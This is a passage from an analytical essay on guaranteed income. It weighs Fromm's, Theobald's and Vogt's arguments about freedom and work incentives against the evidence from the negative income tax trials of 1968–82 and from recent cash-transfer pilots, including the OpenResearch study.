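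Theobald also argued against making the government the employer of last resort, offering a public job to anyone who could not find another. The Commission had recommended this in 1966, starting with half a million jobs. The plan has one clear advantage over a guaranteed income: taxpayers get some work for their money, which would have answered much of Hazlitt's complaint. But Theobald could hardly accept it given what he had said about rights. An official who hands out both the job and the wage can take both away, and public jobs would have tied income to employment more firmly than ever. People unable to work would still have needed a separate payment.

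In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a Family Assistance Plan with an income floor of $1,600 for a family of four, less than half of Theobald's. It required most adults able to work to accept a job or training. The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 and a revised version in 1971, but the Senate never did. Conservatives there objected to its cost and its effect on work, while some liberals thought the floor too low. Congress dropped the plan in 1972.

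## Whether people would live and work well without the threat of hunger

The conservatives who thought Nixon's plan would discourage work were defending an old rule, that whoever does not work shall not eat. Fromm had attacked that rule in his chapter of Theobald's book. He wrote that rulers had always limited people's freedom in two ways, by killing dissenters and, more importantly, by letting people starve if they refused the work and the social conditions on offer. In time the threat of hunger shaped what people thought and felt as well as what they did, so most were never tempted to refuse. Fromm blamed this mainly on there not having been enough to go round for nearly all of history, rather than on rulers' greed.

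Fromm argues that once a country can produce plenty, a guaranteed income can remove the threat of hunger. Someone could then leave a bad job or train for a better one, a wife could leave her husband, and an adolescent could leave home. He also argues that people have a right to food, shelter, medical care and education because they are alive, whether or not they are useful to anyone. A finding that people with a secure income lived much as before could count against his claim about freedom. But a person who accepts the claim about rights would support the income even if many recipients did nothing all day.

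The argument about freedom has lasted well. Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues (2013) put Fromm's chapter first of seventy-four in their research anthology, *Basic Income*. In another chapter, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a more exact account of the wife and the worker. He holds that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, so a wife with no money of her own depends on her husband's goodwill even if he is generous. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects in the same volume that freedom from disease matters more than the freedom to be idle, and that some people need more help than others to be equally free. Her objection counts against replacing public services with cash, but less against Fromm, who wanted more public services too.

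### Why anyone would still work

Fromm took seriously the objection that a guaranteed income would weaken the incentive to work. He first pointed to scientists and artists, who often work for interest or fame, but conceded that gifted people may be a poor guide to everyone else. He then turned to sport and hobbies, in which ordinary people make great efforts for no pay. But people choose these activities and can stop when they like, and others rarely depend on them to finish on time. A society that no longer relies on hunger still has to get people to do the work others need, when it is needed.

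The Prussian civil service is a better example, because other people needed the work its officials did. They were famously efficient and honest on low pay, which Fromm credits to honour, loyalty and duty. But an official who quit still lost his pay. Fromm's example of a medieval carpenter seems to weaken his case. The carpenter wanted to earn enough for his customary standard of living and turned down work beyond that, which Fromm takes to show that people have not always tried to earn as much as they could. But if a guaranteed income had covered that standard, the carpenter might well have stopped working altogether.

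Fromm's evidence on ordinary factory work came from the Hawthorne study, which Elton Mayo of the Harvard Business School made famous. In 1927 Western Electric moved a few women who assembled telephone relays into a separate room at its Hawthorne works in Chicago and began varying their rest breaks and hours. Their output rose by about 30 per cent over about two years. Fromm attributed this to the women having become interested participants in an experiment, and he added that even their health improved.

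That explanation has not held up well. The company had also changed the women's pay, basing their group bonus on the output of a few colleagues instead of a whole department, so each woman's effort made more difference to her own wages. When the company gave a second group the new pay scheme and little else, output rose by about 13 per cent, then fell after the scheme ended. Supervisors also replaced two of the original five assemblers with faster workers, partly because the two talked too much. The psychologist Alex Carey collected these facts in 1967, a year after Fromm's chapter appeared, and concluded that the study supported the old view that money and discipline raise output. Richard Franke and James Kaul reached a similar conclusion from a statistical analysis in 1978, adding the onset of the Depression as a cause. With so few workers and so many changes at once, nobody can separate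 the causes with much confidence. The women were also earning wages throughout, so the study could at most show that interest adds to the effect of pay.

These examples rest on a general claim that people are not lazy by nature and suffer from having nothing to do. Fromm thought that after a month or two of idleness the vast majority would beg to work, even unpaid. He saw the longing to be idle as a symptom of boredom, and compared misuse of the income to eating free sweets, which people would tire of within weeks. He admitted that nobody had yet studied this systematically. He also thought work would have to become attractive enough to compete with idleness. Still, his comparison with sweets gives a fairly definite prediction that any drop in work should fade.

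### Homo consumens and free bread

Fromm's second objection to his own case is that people on $15,000 a year, more than twice what the median family then earned, are probably just as afraid of losing their jobs as people who might go hungry. If so, removing the threat of hunger would not free people from that fear. He explained the fear of the better-off by describing a type of person he called homo consumens, who feels empty, anxious and bored and tries to compensate by consuming more and more. Travel, books and lectures can serve this purpose as well as cigarettes and drink. Industry needs mass consumption and uses advertising to produce such people.

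Fromm argued that Homo consumens always feels poor, because no economy can satisfy unlimited wants. People living on the guaranteed income would therefore feel frustrated and worthless next to those who had more, and people with good salaries would stay tied to their jobs. He concluded that a guaranteed income would solve some economic and social problems but would not have "the radical effect it should".

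Fromm therefore attached conditions to a guaranteed income. Industry should make fewer goods for private consumption and provide more schools, theatres, libraries, parks, hospitals and public transport, which he believed did not arouse greed in the same way. The state should restrict advertising and perhaps tax consumption above some limit. The culture would have to turn from materialism to humanism. These conditions require someone to distinguish good needs from bad ones. Fromm defined good needs as those that make people more alive, productive and sensitive, and pointed out that everyone already makes such a distinction about alcoholism and drug addiction. But it is much easier to agree that alcoholism harms people than to agree on how much they should be allowed to buy.

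His alternative to cash was to make necessities free. Anyone could walk into a bakery and take as much bread as they liked, and the state would pay the baker out of taxes. He expected greedy customers to take too much at first and then only what they needed. Milk, vegetables and fruit would follow, then clothing (he suggested one suit, three shirts and six pairs of socks a year), transport, and eventually housing, with sleeping halls for the young and one small room for an older person or a married couple.

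It is quite plausible that people would take only as much free bread as they need, since there is a limit to how much anyone can eat. *Erich Fromm and Free Access*, an undated article on a World Socialism website, makes the same point about tap water. Such restraint is less plausible with housing, because people don't tire of space or a good location. Fromm's clothing scheme is a ration, which suggests that he saw the difficulty. The article criticizes him for still wanting the state to pay the baker instead of proposing to abolish money altogether. But payment gives the baker a reason to bake for strangers every morning, and the article offers little in its place beyond a belief that people would enjoy the work.

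Fromm also worried that a state which fed everyone could become "a mother goddess with dictatorial qualities". Theobald had tried to prevent this with a constitutional guarantee. Fromm wanted more democracy, including a new lower house based on the decisions of hundreds of thousands of small discussion groups, and a share in management for all of an enterprise's workers. But his proposal for free goods would make the danger worse, because people in a state sleeping hall would depend on the officials who ran it, while people given cash could choose another landlord.

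### Vogt and the unpleasant jobs

Vogt thought it was naive to hope that people would work willingly. In passages that Hazlitt quotes in his essay for FEE, Vogt wrote that people who believed this "seem to have lived sheltered lives". He said it was already hard to find anyone to shine shoes, wash cars, cut brush, mow lawns or carry bags at a railway station. He claimed that millions of service jobs were unfilled because people often preferred to live on small welfare payments, and he asked who would do this work when everyone could live without working.

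Vogt's evidence is weaker than it looks, because under the relief rules of the time a man who turned down a porter's job would usually have gained almost nothing by working. He might have taken the job if he could have kept half the wage. Vogt's question is still a good one. Both he and Fromm described people gaining the power to refuse bad jobs. Employers would then have to pay more, improve the jobs, use machines or leave the work undone. Fromm would have welcomed most of that, but customers, many of them also poor, would pay for some of it.

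### The negative income tax trials

Two years after the book appeared, the federal government began testing how much less people would work. In four trials, researchers assigned low-income families at random to a negative income tax or to a control group, and compared their hours. Burtless, in *The Work Response*, brings the results together:

| Trial | Sample | Floor, as % of the poverty line | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours | Single mothers' hours |
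|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | 50–125 | −1.2% | −24.6% | none enrolled |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | 50–100 | −2.8% | −27.9% | not reported |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | 77–101 | −6.5% | +5.0% | −30.0% |
| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 | 92–135 | −8.8% | −17.9% | −14.0% |

Across the trials, husbands worked an average of 7 per cent less, or about three fewer weeks a year, and wives and single mothers worked 17 per cent less. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, reports that most of the men did not change how much they worked. The average fell because a minority spent longer out of work, often between jobs. Some men behaved a little like the one in Hazlitt's example, but far fewer than Hazlitt expected.

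Hazlitt's man, however, would have lost nearly everything he gained by working, whereas the families in the trials typically lost about half. Moffitt estimated that each ten-point rise in the reduction rate cut husbands' work by 0.3 hours a week and wives' by 1.2. By his estimates, raising the rate from 50 per cent to Theobald's 90 would cut husbands' work by another 1.2 hours and wives' by 4.8. Single mothers would work about two hours more, apparently to make up the lost income. These projections are only rough guesses, because no trial tested a rate as high as 90 per cent.

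The Seattle and Denver results go against Fromm's prediction that the effect would fade. The programme promised most families three years of payments, but it promised some five. According to Burtless, husbands in the five-year group cut their hours most in the third and fourth years, by 13 per cent, and single mothers cut theirs most in the fifth, by 32 per cent. The fall in earnings also made the programme expensive. Two-parent families received about $2,700 more in public money than the control group but earned almost $1,800 less, so their incomes rose by only about $900.

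Some of the reduction appeared only because families underreported their earnings, which brought them larger payments. When researchers checked employers' records in Gary, the whole fall in earnings disappeared. Riddell and Riddell's *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2021) found that the random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle. It also found that in Denver, and in a similar Canadian trial in Manitoba, single parents who had been on welfare beforehand worked more under the new scheme, as one would expect if the old welfare rules had been taking away most of their wages.

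Fromm's example of the wife who could leave also became a political issue. In 1981 the GAO, Congress's auditor, noted interim findings from Seattle and Denver that the payments had increased family break-ups by about 44 per cent. Senators treated this as evidence against a national programme, although Fromm would have counted at least some of the separations as gains in freedom. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker disputed the finding in a 1990 re-analysis, so it is a doubtful basis for either view.

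### Cash payments since 2017

The best recent evidence comes from a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. Like Theobald, Altman expected technology to displace workers. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the results. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Illinois and Texas. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the others received $50. The payments did not depend on earnings, so any fall in work came from people having more money, not from losing some of the payment as they earned more.

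Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, a fall of 4 per cent, and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut back by about as much. They used the extra time mostly for leisure, and the effect grew over the study, although some recipients seemed to be returning to work as the payments neared their end. These results are hard to reconcile with Fromm's claim that people would tire of idleness as they tire of sweets, though he could answer that the jobs were as dull as before. They are equally hard to reconcile with Vogt's fears, since recipients still did about 96 per cent as much work as the control group. But $12,000 a year was not enough for most households to live on, so few people in the trial could have done without a job.

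The results are also disappointing for Fromm's hopes about freedom. Recipients were more interested in starting businesses, but not clearly more likely to start one. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change in completed degrees, marriage or divorce, and no improvement in the quality of people's jobs. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second. The simpler explanation is that people get used to having more money, though Fromm might have said that homo consumens had raised his expectations.

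Smaller trials have produced very different results. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a paper for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised and reported effects on employment, which ranged from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20, with an average rise of 0.8. But employment fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest, which had more than half of all the recipients.

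The large trials deserve more weight. Half of the thirty pilots paid 151 people or fewer. With about that many recipients, a control group of similar size and half of everyone in work, chance alone will often produce a difference of five or six percentage points between the two groups' employment rates. Many pilots also lost touch with a third or more of their participants. These problems make it hard to accept the conclusion of the Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. The memo, from an advocacy group that has funded pilots itself, reviews more than 40 pilots and reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 per cent of them. Counting pilots this way gives a small, noisy one as much weight as a large one.

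The sociologist Lynn Chancer (2024) defends Fromm on similar grounds in *How Fromm's Ideas Resonate Politically as well as Philosophically*. Chancer argues that a guaranteed income follows naturally from his humanism, and that experiments support his view that people would work with more commitment and passion. The large trials support only the more modest claim that most people keep working when they receive some money unconditionally.

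Vogt also feared that the payments would increase the population, and Kirkus Reviews took this as his main objection. Fromm worried about population growth too, and listed stopping it among the conditions for any plan to succeed. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that the OpenResearch payments had no significant effect on births, and could rule out an increase of more than about 15 per cent. They note that a trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid $400 a month for nine months, did increase pregnancies. Neither trial fully tests Theobald's plan, which would have raised a family's guaranteed income by at least $600 a year for each additional child. The OpenResearch payment stayed the same however many children people had.

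### Temporary payments and a permanent right

Recipients in all these trials knew the money would stop. Moffitt points out that this could bias the results in either direction. People might work less than they would under a permanent programme, taking time off while someone else paid for it, or they might work more, keeping jobs they would need later. The larger response in Seattle and Denver's five-year group suggests the second effect was stronger there, so a permanent income at the poverty line would probably reduce work by more than the three-year results indicate. Another problem is that the recent trials overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath.

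A trial with a few thousand recipients also could not test Fromm and Vogt's main disagreement, which was about how work would change if everyone could refuse it. A few applicants with an extra $1,000 a month gave an employer in Dallas no reason to raise wages. If every applicant had enough to live on, the employer might have to raise them, and some of the jobs on Vogt's list might then pay well enough to attract people. Prices would probably rise too, and workers would have to pay taxes to fund the scheme, whereas the money for the trials came from outside. People who had grown up with the income might also see idleness differently. Fromm expected the most from this change, which would take a generation to observe.
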